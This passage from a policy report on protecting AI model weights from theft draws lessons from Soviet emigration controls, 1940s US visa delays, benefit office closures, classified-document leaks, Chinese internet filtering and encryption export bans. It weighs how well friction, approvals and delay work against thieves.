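Thefts from the leading developers may also have happened without outsiders knowing. The Financial Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (2026) reported in December that reviews had found both companies insufficiently protected against sophisticated attempts to steal weights. This finding is not evidence of a theft, but it makes the lack of known thefts less reassuring. California's law would not necessarily reveal a theft, because its rule on reporting stolen weights is narrow.

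In April 2026 US senators sent the same questions to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights and how that number had changed. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), they also asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and had policies for notifying the government of security threats. The senators sensibly asked about more than successful thefts, but to judge whether friction works, they would also need to know how many attempts the companies blocked and how many people had the chance to try.

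## Where the comparison with controls on people holds and fails

We cannot tell from the known leaks how many people a slow procedure discouraged. Government records about people give a better idea, because officials count emigrants, visas and benefit claims. These records also provide the best evidence that paperwork can have the effect of a ban. The Soviet Union cut Jewish emigration by 98% in five years without passing a new law against it. In 1941 American consuls left more than a third of the German immigration quota unused, although hundreds of thousands of people had joined the waiting list. More recently, closing local Social Security offices in the United States reduced the number of people receiving disability benefits without changing who was eligible.

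### Soviet exit permission

Soviet citizens could not emigrate without an exit visa from OVIR, the visa and registration office. To apply, they first needed an invitation from a relative abroad, usually in Israel for Jews and in West Germany for ethnic Germans.

Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union rose by nearly 20% in 1977, about 70% in 1978 and about 80% in 1979, according to Reddaway (1984), *Soviet Policies on Dissent and Emigration*. It collapsed after 1979. The yearly totals below come from Salitan (1989), *The Dynamics of Emigration and Nationality in the Soviet Union*.

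| Year | Jewish emigrants | German emigrants |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 51,320 | 7,226 |
| 1980 | 21,471 | 6,954 |
| 1981 | 9,447 | 3,773 |
| 1982 | 2,688 | 2,071 |
| 1983 | 1,314 | 1,447 |
| 1984 | 896 | 913 |
| 1985 | 1,140 | 460 |
| 1986 | 914 | 753 |
| 1987 | 8,155 | 14,488 |

The main change was in which invitations the offices accepted. *The Right to Leave* (1979), a report in the underground human rights journal *A Chronicle of Current Events*, describes the change in Kiev. On 20 November 1979 the head of the city's OVIR told applicants that, under new instructions, only people with parents, children or siblings abroad could leave, and that the rest should get a job. Officials had already cancelled the permission of at least 50 families because their relatives were "too distant".

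The government did not put a limit of this kind into a published decree until 1 January 1987. Departures then rose almost ninefold within the year, mainly because officials let out people they had previously refused. Emigration had therefore collapsed while the written rules stayed the same, and it recovered just after they became stricter. This timing supports Reddaway's view that "simple administrative measures" caused the fall.

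It is less clear that slow processing kept people from leaving. In January 1979 one Odessa office had a backlog of 1,000 applicants, opened three days a week and processed 60 applications a day, according to a campaigner quoted in JTA's *Jacobson*, a news agency report. At that rate, the office would have cleared the backlog in under six weeks. JTA's *Precipitous Decline in Soviet Jewish Emigration* reports that about 1,000 Jews in Odessa received exit visas that April, but only 30 did a year later. Emigration reached a record in 1979 despite the queue, but refusals then nearly ended it.

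Many people who wanted to leave probably never received a refusal. If emigration had continued at half the 1979 level, about 180,000 Jews would have left between 1980 and 1986. About 38,000 did, more than 140,000 fewer. Salitan puts the number of outstanding refusal cases at about 11,000 when officials began to review them in 1987. Some cases covered whole families, and half the 1979 level is only a guess at what would have happened. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the missing emigrants had given up, never applied or could not get an office to accept their papers.

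Applying brought hardship even to those who succeeded. In Kiev, people had to leave their jobs before applying, because employers would not otherwise provide a certificate that OVIR required. An Odessa couple needed their parents' consent, and the KGB, the security police, frightened both mothers out of giving it. A Moscow official told another applicant to get a job and a good reference. When he replied that his disability barred him from working, she treated this as a further reason to refuse.

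The state also used force. Reddaway counted an average of 87 known political arrests a year in 1975–78 and 238 in 1980–82, and the people arrested included campaigners for emigration. More importantly, leaving without permission was already forbidden. In this report's terms, the Soviet Union had a licence requirement and quietly stopped granting most licences. This is strong evidence that a government with a permit system doesn't need a new ban, but we can learn little from it about friction that has no prohibition behind it.

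### American visas in 1940 and 1941

The United States also had a permit system. A 1924 law set a yearly quota for each country of birth, and from 1938 the quota for people born in Germany, including Austria, was 27,370. The waiting list reached 309,782 in June 1939, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, so someone joining it then would have waited more than 11 years. Consuls issued every visa the quota allowed in the 1939 quota year and all but 15 in 1940.

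On 26 June 1940, Assistant Secretary of State Breckinridge Long sent his colleagues a memorandum on reducing immigration. He proposed telling consuls to demand more evidence and use administrative devices to "postpone and postpone and postpone the granting of the visas" (DocsTeach, 1940). Long thought this could stop immigrants only temporarily, and that a more definite stop would require proclaiming an emergency, which he assumed the government was not ready to do. In an attached note, Avra Warren, the head of the Visa Division, warned that suspending the quotas indefinitely would require legislation.

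Long therefore saw delay as a substitute for a ban that the department had no authority to impose. The government never used his plan to halt all immigration (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, *Breckinridge Long*), but Secretary of State Cordell Hull soon told officials abroad to refuse a visa if they had any doubt about the applicant. In 1941 consuls filled only 62% of the German quota (Erbelding and Broek 2018, *German bombs and US bureaucrats*), leaving about 10,400 places unused.

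*State Department Response to the Holocaust* (2022), published by ADST, an association that records diplomatic history, says secret policies cut visas almost in half. The war was also a major cause, because applicants had to show a paid ship ticket and the number of ships bringing Jewish refugees to New York fell from 61 in June 1939 to 14 in June 1941. Nobody can say how many of the 10,400 places consuls would have filled under the old instructions.

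In July 1941, the State Department made the process even harder. It generally barred applicants with close relatives in German-occupied territory and sent every application to a committee in Washington. A consul could still refuse someone the committee had approved. Officials said they wanted stricter control, not less immigration, but JTA's *U.S. Closed as Asylum for Persecuted Refugees, Survey Shows* found that thousands of applications were piling up in Washington.

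Each delay was worse because refugees had to meet several requirements at once. A visa was valid for four months, and in that time the refugee also had to obtain an exit permit, transit visas and passage on a ship. If one document came late, another could expire, and the applicant had to start again.

Otto Frank, Anne Frank's father, applied for visas at the US consulate in Rotterdam in 1938. German bombs destroyed the consulate and its files in May 1940. He began again in 1941, with help from a friend who ran the US Housing Authority, but Germany closed the consulate that July. Erbelding and Broek found no evidence that an American official ever interviewed him or refused the family a visa.

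### What happened when benefit offices closed

Wars and arrests make it hard to isolate the effect of paperwork in these two cases. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) isolates that effect better by studying closures of US Social Security Administration field offices, which help disabled people apply for benefits. State-level examiners make the medical decisions, so closing a field office makes applying harder without changing the medical test.

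Deshpande and Li studied 118 office closings. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later, using data from before and after the first group's offices closed. Both groups eventually lost an office, so they are less likely to have differed in some other important way. The comparison also removes the effects of national trends, such as a recession, that affected both groups.

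After an office closed, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%, and both effects lasted at least two years. The added inconvenience looks small, however. The drive to the nearest open office took about ten minutes longer, the average walk-in wait at neighbouring offices rose by 4.8 minutes, and processing there took 3.4 days longer. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at the neighbouring offices, only 4% to distance, and the remaining 42% to other difficulties of switching offices.

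This is the best evidence here that friction alone changes what people do, though nine in ten would-be applicants still applied.

### Who gives up

Economists call a hurdle that people must clear to get something an ordeal. Research on administrative burden covers much the same ground: the time, effort and confusion involved in dealing with an official body. In a simple model, a person applies if

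*q* × *B* > *c*,

where *B* is the value of what they want, *q* is the chance of getting it and *c* is the cost of applying. Kiev's rules raised *c* by making people give up their jobs, and lowered *q* by refusing most of them. This fits Salitan's observation that fewer people applied in regions where visas were hard to get.

Ordeals can be useful if the right people give up. In 1982 the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that a tedious application might direct aid to the poor, because people with well-paid work would not spend the time. Bertrand, Mullainathan and Shafir replied in 2004 that ordeals may deter those most in need. Deshpande and Li show that the original model can produce either result. An ordeal that takes time mostly deters people whose time is valuable, but one that takes skill with forms mostly deters people who find forms difficult.

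Experiments have also gone both ways. Deshpande and Li cite one in Indonesia in which making households apply in person for a welfare programme screened out more of the richer ones. In their own study, the wrong people gave up, at least by the government's standard. They measure this by dividing the share of recipients who remained by the share of applicants who remained:

0.84 / 0.90 ≈ 0.93.

A result below 1 means that the average applicant had become less likely to qualify. Each postcode area lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards a quarter. If all the lost awards came from people not applying, nearly 80% of those people would have qualified, compared with about half of applicants before the closings. The effect was largest for people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved,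 though the closings were worthwhile if only the most severely disabled deserve benefits.

For weights, the same model implies that a slow procedure may deter legitimate users before it deters a thief, because the thief may value access more than anyone else. Suppose a request takes an engineer an hour, worth $300, has a 95% chance of approval and would save $500 of work. The engineer applies, since the expected saving of $475 is more than the $300 cost. If the form grows to two hours, the cost rises to $600 and the engineer gives up. A thief who expects $1 million for the file would continue even with a 1% chance of success, since the expected gain is still $10,000.

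The longer form still helps a little. Suppose it reduces requests from 1,000 a year to 500, and the one dishonest request is among those that remain. The approver has half as many to read and may pay more attention to each. But the form has removed only honest requests, some of which may have been for important work. A company should find out which requests disappeared before it counts the reduction as a security gain.

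### Why paperwork was enough

Officials in all three cases could stop an applicant by doing nothing, because they controlled something the applicant could not get elsewhere. An emigrant needed an exit visa, a refugee an immigration visa and a disabled person a payment.

Each person also needed a separate decision, so a small change in instructions affected thousands of cases. While applicants waited, they used up their savings, their documents expired and, in wartime, their routes out closed. Some gave up, and for others it became too late to leave.

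Finally, officials who wanted fewer people to leave could judge their success by how many left in total. Even in 1984, the lowest year, 896 Jews left the Soviet Union. The Laubs, an ethnic German family, received permission in December 1979 after writing to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that they would rather burn themselves to death than stay. Such exceptions did not undermine the policy, and may have helped it by removing people who were causing embarrassment.

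### One copy is enough

A company guarding its weights cannot tolerate exceptions in this way. Suppose people would steal 50 copies a year without controls, and each theft is independent of the others. The table shows the effect of reducing thefts by different amounts.

| Reduction in thefts | Expected thefts a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 5 | 99% |
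| 98% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.8% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.98% | 0.01 | 1% |

A 90% cut in emigration is a great success for a state that wants to keep its people, but a company that cuts thefts by 90% is still almost certain to lose its model. Even with a 98% cut, the size of the Soviet reduction, a theft within a year would be more likely than not, and the chance grows over time, as in the earlier calculation for staff with access.

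The contrast with controls on people is weaker if thieves keep their copies to themselves. Two foreign intelligence services with the model may be worse than one, so preventing the second theft has some value. But once somebody posts the file publicly, preventing further thefts achieves almost nothing.

A state that controls emigration can check whether its policy is working by counting the people who have left. A company can't check its controls on model weights the same way, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the company can count only the thefts it detects.

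Emigration can spread too, but more slowly. Salitan points out that people who emigrate to rejoin family leave other relatives behind, who may then want to follow. Soviet officials could still refuse each of those relatives, whereas someone who has copied the weights can make a thousand more copies without anyone's permission.

### The thief does not apply

Paperwork can stop a thief only if every way to reach the weights requires an approval. Otherwise, the thief will avoid the approval system. Emigrants had to deal with the visa office because border guards and shipping companies stopped people who had no visa. A company has to build an equivalent barrier, for example by splitting the encryption key between two people. An approver who does nothing then blocks the request, as an idle visa official did.

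People can also get around a slow procedure by bribing the officials who run it. After the Rotterdam consulate lost its waiting list in the bombing, applicants had to show their old receipts to recover their places. Erbelding and Broek report that clerks took bribes to move people up the list, and a police investigation implicated at least a dozen applicants. The clerks could sell places because applicants were desperate and the official record was gone. An AI company that makes access scarce also gives people a reason to bribe the staff who approve it.

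### Delay harms people but not files

The Soviet and American delays did serious harm to people with a strong claim to a quick answer. Anne Frank and her sister Margot died in the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp in February 1945. A file has no interest in leaving, so a company does it no wrong by delaying it for a month. This is a good reason to accept much slower procedures for weights than any government should impose on refugees.

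Staff who wait for the file lose time, but that is usually a much smaller harm. Some rules also burden people for who they are. If a company has to sort its engineers by nationality to comply with deemed-export rules, it is controlling people as well as a file, and those engineers can fairly ask for reasons and an appeal.

A company should therefore not copy the features that made the Soviet procedure so discouraging. Applicants had to leave their jobs, which punished everyone who asked, whatever the merits of the request.

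### What carries over to honest staff

Most people who handle weights do apply for access. They are employees who need to fix a fault or run an experiment, and they don't plan to steal anything. For them, the Social Security study is a better guide than the Soviet case. If a few extra minutes and days can deter one in ten people from claiming benefits they may badly need, a modest form can probably discourage an engineer from opening the weights for convenience.

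Congestion mattered much more than distance in that study, and the same may be true of approvals. Appointing too few approvers restricts access as surely as permitting fewer users, but without the company deciding whose work matters most. New staff, who don't know which approver answers quickly or how to word a request, may give up first. Adding approvers would shorten the queue without making any individual check less strict.

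### Obstruction that nobody has to defend

Unwritten obstruction appeals to officials because a published rule gives opponents something to attack. In the early 1970s the Soviet government imposed a steep education tax on emigrants, but Reddaway reports that it soon stopped collecting the tax after heavy criticism. The quieter measures of 1979 lasted until 1987. The comparison is imperfect, since the Soviet Union had more to lose from Western anger in the early 1970s than after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Foreign campaigners also noticed the 1979 measures within months. But officials could deny that there was a policy, and by 1983 an officially sponsored committee was claiming that divided families had been reunited and nobody else wanted to leave.

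American officials avoided a similar test. Between 1938 and 1941 members of Congress introduced many bills to restrict or end immigration, but none passed. The State Department then reduced immigration by instruction. For temporary visitors, Long's memorandum proposed a rule that would formally apply to every country, with "private instructions" to the Visa Division on which nationalities to exclude. Long feared that openly singling out Germany would invite retaliation.

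No one held Long to account for more than three years. In November 1943 he told a congressional committee that the United States had accepted 580,000 refugees since 1933. The true figure was less than half that, as critics quickly showed once he published his testimony. He lost control of the Visa Division in January 1944. By contrast, the June 2026 order against Anthropic had a date, a signature and a named target, and it drew a lawsuit within two weeks.

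The same temptation could arise with AI models. A government that does not want to defend a ban on sending weights to an ally could leave licence applications unanswered. A company could keep an outside auditor waiting for access and call the delay a security review. In either case, the applicant would have no refusal to appeal, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the delay was deliberate or the office was overworked.

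The body that grants access can make such obstruction visible by publishing its criteria and reporting how many requests it received, how many it refused and how long the slowest tenth took. It should also have a deadline for each decision. For weights, a missed deadline must not count as approval, because an attacker could then gain access by flooding the approvers with requests. Instead, the request should go to a more senior person, who has to approve it or sign a refusal that gives reasons.

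## Where the comparison with controls on documents holds and fails

Model weights resemble secret documents more closely than they resemble emigrants, because officials can count the people who have left, but someone can copy a document without removing the original. Governments also have long experience of guarding documents. Even so, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira took large numbers of American secrets while doing jobs that gave them legitimate access. On a larger scale, China's internet filtering and the American export ban on encryption show how friction and prohibition affect information that millions of people could obtain.

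### How governments guard secret documents

In the United States, officials classify a document by the harm its release could do. Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, information is "confidential" if its release could damage national security, "secret" if the damage could be serious, and "top secret" if the damage could be exceptionally grave.

To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance, which an agency grants after a background check, and must sign a promise not to disclose secrets. They also need a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that information. An analyst with a top secret clearance who studies North Korean missiles has no right to read about an agent in Moscow. For the most sensitive subjects, agencies create compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. Logs record who opened each document, and some tasks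 require two people. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for each count of unlawfully keeping or disclosing national defence information.

This combines a procedure with a ban, like the best-protected case in the first table of this report. Its weak point is the need-to-know rule, because someone has to judge whether each reader needs each document. Computer networks often open a file to anyone with the right clearance instead. The staff who maintain those networks, as Snowden and Teixeira did, may be able to open almost everything, although their work rarely requires them to read any of it.

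### Snowden and the two-person rule

Snowden worked in Hawaii as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The Department of Defense Inspector General, who audited the agency in 2016, estimated that Snowden took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, or roughly 5,000 a day. US prosecutors charged him in June 2013, while he was in Hong Kong, and he has lived in Russia since. In the deterrence formula, *p* was 1, because he named himself, but *r* was close to zero.

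The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, announced a "two-man rule" that same month. A press report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) describes a second check on each attempt by any of the agency's 1,000 system administrators to access sensitive information. Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013) reports Alexander's diagnosis that too many people had access. In July, Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter said administrators now had to work with a colleague when accessing the most sensitive intelligence, Fox News reported. Richard Ledgett of the NSA later spoke of two-person control of every place where someone could access data, according to VOA.

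Most of the public evidence on how well this worked comes from the 2016 audit, which the government released with heavy redactions. The auditors examined seven of the NSA's 40 reforms and judged two effective, two partly complete and three ineffective. The two-person rule was one of the partly complete reforms, but the auditors tested only a version that covered physical entry to data centres and machine rooms, so their findings don't show whether anyone properly checked administrators' electronic access to documents.

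The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, and they also criticised the supervision of people inside the rooms. Having a second person at the door helps little if either person can then work unobserved at an open rack.

The NSA also struggled to reduce the number of people with special access. Before the reforms it did not know how many there were, and officials told the auditors that they no longer had the spreadsheet used for the count. The agency withdrew access from some users and made them reapply. It then reported a reduction, but the number rose steadily once people began to re-enrol. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA cut the number of system administrators, who were only part of the group with special access.

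The same thing happened with "data transfer agents", the staff allowed to move files on removable media. The NSA compared the number of applications in early 2014 with an earlier estimate that it could not support, and declared the reform complete. The number of approved agents grew over the next 12 months. At an AI company, staff with this permission could bypass a cap on outbound data by carrying a model out on a portable drive.

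In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 reforms. The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the agency had reported some as complete when it had made only partial progress. The agency replied that it had acted urgently after the leak, that its layers of defence had significantly reduced the risk, and that no measure could eliminate it. The reply is fair about the risk, but it doesn't explain why the agency counted partly finished reforms as complete.

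Nobody outside the NSA can say whether the two-person rule has stopped a leak, but it did not stop all of them. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another contractor who had worked there, and prosecutors said he had been taking secret material home for about 20 years. The reforms do not seem to have exposed him in the three years after Snowden's leak.

### Teixeira and the colleagues who noticed

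Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He posted secret documents on the chat platform Discord, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21.

The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* announced the findings of the service's inspector general, who examined the unit separately from the criminal case. Teixeira acted alone, but people around him had seen warning signs. The Independent quotes the finding that three members of the unit knew they had a duty to report what they knew about his "intelligence-seeking" to security officials and "intentionally failed to do so".

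Some colleagues feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general judged that a full report from any of the three would probably have shortened the leak by several months. If each had independently had a 50% chance of speaking up, the chance of all three staying silent would have been only one in eight. But people in the same unit share habits and loyalties, so three witnesses may provide little more protection than one.

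The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to a colonel, and removed the wing's commander, according to MeriTalk. Teixeira later pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The threat of such a sentence had not deterred him. He was showing off to online friends, not selling secrets, whereas the deterrence formula assumes a person who weighs the gain against the penalty.

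The case suggests that an AI company should make the consequences of reporting suspicious behaviour less drastic. If the only possible response is to end a colleague's career, people will wait until they are certain before reporting. A company could pause the person's access to the weights for a few days while a separate team investigates. People could then report a suspicion without being sure, and an honest engineer would lose little.

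The Teixeira case also suggests a way to tell whether someone needs access, which is to check whether they could do their job without it. Teixeira's job was to keep the computers running, and he could do that without reading intelligence reports. Engineers who maintain the servers that run a model rarely need to copy its weights, so their accounts should not allow it.

### Internet filtering as friction

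China's government controls information for hundreds of millions of people, so it can't vet or watch each one as an agency does its staff. Margaret Roberts's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) divides its methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threats of punishment, aimed mainly at journalists, activists and people with large followings. Flooding means distracting people with other material, including an estimated 448 million social media posts a year by government workers.

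Friction affects most of the public. The main example is the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. People can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the sites they visit, but this takes time and usually money. Roberts compares this friction to a tax on information. Surveys found that only about 3–5% of urban residents used a VPN. Many non-users who knew about VPNs said they had no reason to use one, didn't know how or found it too much bother, and very few mentioned fear.

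The friction also works because it is hard to notice. Only half of urban internet users knew that the firewall existed, and someone who reaches a blocked page may blame a bad connection. People who get round the firewall tend to be richer, younger, better educated and more interested in politics. As with the closed Social Security offices, getting past the obstacle depends on people's means and skills as well as on how much they want to.

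Friction of this kind is weaker when demand for the restricted thing suddenly rises. After the government blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, people in mainland China downloaded what Roberts believes were millions of VPNs. Many had only wanted their usual entertainment, but Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* describes how they soon moved on to banned political sites. An AI company that abruptly withdraws a tool its researchers use every day may likewise prompt them to look for ways around the controls, so it would do better to have the replacement ready first.

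### What happened when students got free access

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested whether removing cost and inconvenience is enough to make people read blocked news. They studied about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them a free 18-month subscription to a fast tool for bypassing the firewall. The tool took less than a minute to set up and normally cost $25 a month. For four months, they also encouraged a random subset of the students with subscriptions to read foreign news.

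Of the 313 students who got only the free bypass tool, 55% activated it. By comparison, 86% of students given a free video-streaming account activated it within a week. Of those who activated the bypass tool, 27% did not go on to use it actively, and fewer than 5% of the active users, or about six people, regularly read foreign news sites.

The encouragement had two stages. For two months, newsletters told students about foreign news sites, with almost no effect. For the next two months, students could earn $2.50 for each of four quizzes if they found the answers on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Those who had activated the tool then spent 5.6 minutes a week on the site on average, up from almost nothing. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the encouraged group paid to renew the tool when the free period ended.

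Chen and Yang conclude that censorship works partly because people underestimate the value of what they can't see. Yang told the American Economic Association that it was necessary to consider demand for information as well as supply. The students all came from universities in one city, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the experiment is unusually good evidence because the students who got the tool were chosen at random.

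The result fits the earlier point that mild friction is enough to stop staff who have little use for a copy of the weights. But payments of at most $10 per student changed what people did with access they already had, and a foreign intelligence service can offer an engineer far more.

Filtering, like control of emigration, can succeed despite leaks that would ruin a developer. Chen and Yang cite estimates that China had more than 721 million internet users in 2016 and that about 3% of them, or over 21 million people, regularly bought tools to bypass the firewall. The government can tolerate this because news spreads imperfectly. When one student read about a censored event, their roommate became only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly, whereas someone who receives a copy of a weight file gets all of it.

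### Encryption and published code

Until 1996, the United States classed encryption software as a munition and formally banned companies from exporting any above a strict strength limit. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes the aim as delaying the spread of strong encryption abroad.

The ban led many companies to sell weaker versions of their products overseas or stay out of foreign markets. But the basic method of modern encryption had been public since 1976, when two American researchers published it, and programmers in other countries could write their own software. By the mid-1990s foreign-made encryption was readily available, and experts projected that American firms would lose billions of dollars.

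The ban was least effective against code that someone had already published, because investigating the publisher could not remove copies from other people's computers. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting messages, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The Justice Department investigated him for three years, according to Reason's *When Encryption Was a Crime*. He risked a million-dollar fine and five years in prison, but the government dropped the case without charging him.

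BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy* recounts that in 1995 Zimmermann arranged for MIT Press to publish PGP's source code as a book and applied for a licence to export the book. The application was awkward for the government, which does not normally stop people from sending books abroad. Officials had already decided in another case that a printed book of encryption code could be exported without a licence, but that a floppy disk with the same code needed one. Anyone abroad who bought the book could type the code into a computer.

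Nobody could do this with a frontier model, because the example model's 1.05 trillion weights would fill 700 million pages at 1,500 weights a page. A foreign reader of the 1976 paper could also write a working encryption program without stealing anything, but someone who reads about a frontier model still has to spend a great deal of money to train one. Unlike the ban on exporting encryption, a ban on exporting closed weights therefore protects something that foreigners can't easily recreate.

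Once the weights are public, the two cases look much the same. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of the period, describes the controls as increasingly ineffective at stopping encryption from spreading. The government loosened them in stages from 1996 and removed almost all restrictions on retail products in September 1999. Kehl and colleagues favour strong encryption, so they stress the ban's drawbacks. The ban may still have achieved some of its aim, since ordinary customers abroad bought whatever was on sale and used weaker products for years, though it did not delay people who looked for something better.

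### Weights in one place, know-how everywhere

The know-how behind a model resembles encryption code in some ways more than the weights do. It includes methods for designing, training and running models, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but insights are scattered and range from an idea that fits in a sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code.

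Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways, in nine categories, for an attacker to obtain insights. The experts they consulted rated recruiting or manipulating people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. They mainly propose dividing insights into compartments, as with secret documents, so that few people know a whole method and few devices hold it. This slows research, because researchers normally make progress by sharing their findings.

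Unlike stolen weights, a stolen insight is not ready to use, but a thief with the means to apply it can use it in every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had stolen this method before it was published could have made all their later models more useful.

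Weights also overlap with insights, because they can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A company may reasonably protect weights more strictly than insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights, but it can't treat the theft of weights as the loss of only one product.

The table compares these with people and documents.

| | People | Documents | Model weights | Training know-how |
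|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One person | One page to millions | About a terabyte for a frontier model | A sentence to a large body of code |
| Cost of a copy | Nobody can copy a person | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, once the thief has a fast route out | A short conversation for a simple idea |
| Is a part useful? | Does not apply | Yes, often a single page | Usually not, though part of some models may work | Yes, often a single technique |
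| Can someone memorise it? | Does not apply | The main points | No | Often |
| What a user needs | The person's cooperation | A reader who understands it | Suitable chips and the model's architecture | Chips, data and skilled engineers |
| How fast it loses value | Over a working life | Hours to decades | Probably months to a few years | Weeks to years |
| Can the owner recall it? | Sometimes, if the person returns | Rarely, once others have copies | Only from a known thief who has not shared it | No, because people can't unlearn it |

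### Why weights are easier to guard than documents

A document is useful only if somebody reads it. Each legitimate reader can photograph, print or remember it, so an agency has to trust everyone it informs. A model can be run without anyone looking at its weights, so very few people need to know the weights themselves.

Officials also have to decide how secret each of millions of documents is, and they rate some too high and others too low. A developer has only a few models to classify and already knows that the complete weights are sensitive. It can also list the machines that hold them. For a popular model there may be thousands of these machines, but they are in data centres, whereas documents are spread across offices and carried in briefcases.

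The size of model weights also makes them harder to steal, though by less than it seems. If Snowden's 1.5 million documents averaged 700 kilobytes each, they came to about 1.05 terabytes, as much as the example model. A patient insider may therefore be able to remove a terabyte where nobody controls how data leaves. But interrupting a theft of weights can prevent nearly all the harm, because a tenth of a model's weights usually doesn't work. If the agency had caught Snowden after he copied a tenth of the documents, it would still have lost 150,000 secrets.

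### Why they are harder to guard

A complete copy of a model keeps working without further access to its source. Stolen documents describe the world as it was when they were written, and the ones Snowden took go no later than May 2013. A stolen model can answer questions that nobody had thought of at the time of the theft, and the thief can train it further on newer information.

An agency can also limit the damage from a leaked document by changing a code, bringing an agent home or cancelling an operation, so that the document is out of date. A developer can't change what stolen weights do. It can only help other people prepare for how a thief might use the model, for example by fixing software flaws that the model could find.

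Dividing documents into compartments limits what any one leaker can take, but this method does not suit model weights. An agency can keep its Russian files apart from its Chinese ones and still use both, whereas a model runs at full strength only with all its parts. Splitting the encryption key between two people is the closest equivalent, but it protects only the stored file.

Someone who steals a million documents also needs time to find the important ones and understand them, while someone who steals a model and has the right chips can have it running soon afterwards without understanding how it works.

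### How much a delay is worth

By default, American agencies declassify documents after 25 years, with exceptions for matters such as the identity of a source. Few models will need protection for that long, so a control that only delays a thief may be worth more for weights than for documents.

Suppose it takes *L* months after a model is finished for someone else to publish weights that are just as good, and a thief finishes copying the model after *D* months. The thief then has an advantage over people who rely on published models for

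max(0, *L* − *D*)

months. If *L* is six, as the US evaluation of GLM-5.2 suggests, a thief who copies the model on the first day gains six months. At a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, copying the full example file takes about four months, which leaves two. If the harm is proportional to the length of the advantage, the delay prevents two-thirds of it. A thief who compresses the file to a quarter of its size needs only one month and keeps five.

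The stolen model also falls behind the newest closed models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better methods make computing power about three times as effective each year, and that developers train leading models with about five times as much of it each year. Together, these trends multiply the effective computing power behind the best models by about 15 each year. The newest model would have about 2.5 times as much behind it as the stolen one after four months, and 225 times as much after two years. These figures extrapolate past trends, and a model's usefulness does not grow in proportion to its computing power. But the stolen model will soon be inadequate for a rival who wants the best one on the market.

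A delay is most valuable when defenders can use the time. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, four months may let companies use it to find and repair many of them before an attacker gets the model. A delay helps less if the thief wants to make a biological weapon, because the weapon would be just as deadly after better models come out, and governments may need years to prepare vaccines and other defences. Once someone publishes an equivalent model, the stolen copy is still dangerous but adds no further danger.

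Delay also helps less against a thief with lasting access to a company's network. If copying each new model takes four months, the thief is always about four months behind the company, while someone who waits for published models is six months behind. The cap has reduced the thief's gain to two months, but the thief gets that gain again with every new model. The company therefore also needs to detect the thief and remove them before the next model.

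The six-month figure could also change. If the developers of the best open-weight models stopped publishing them, *L* might grow to several years, and a four-month delay would prevent only a small part of the thief's advantage. *L* is also longer for a model that a company uses internally before release, since it may be well ahead of anything the public has seen. If the thief publishes the stolen weights, everyone else catches up at once, which shortens *L* for all weaker closed models.

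Stolen know-how can stay useful for longer than stolen weights, because it helps the thief build the next model. Protecting weights for six months is much less useful if an employee explains the training method to a competitor during that time.

A company could also borrow from classification the practice of setting a date to review how secret each model still needs to be. Once an equally capable model is public, guarding the old one just as strictly takes up time that approvers could spend on newer models. Before relaxing the controls, the company should check that the old weights would not reveal methods it still uses, and that the public model can do the same dangerous things.
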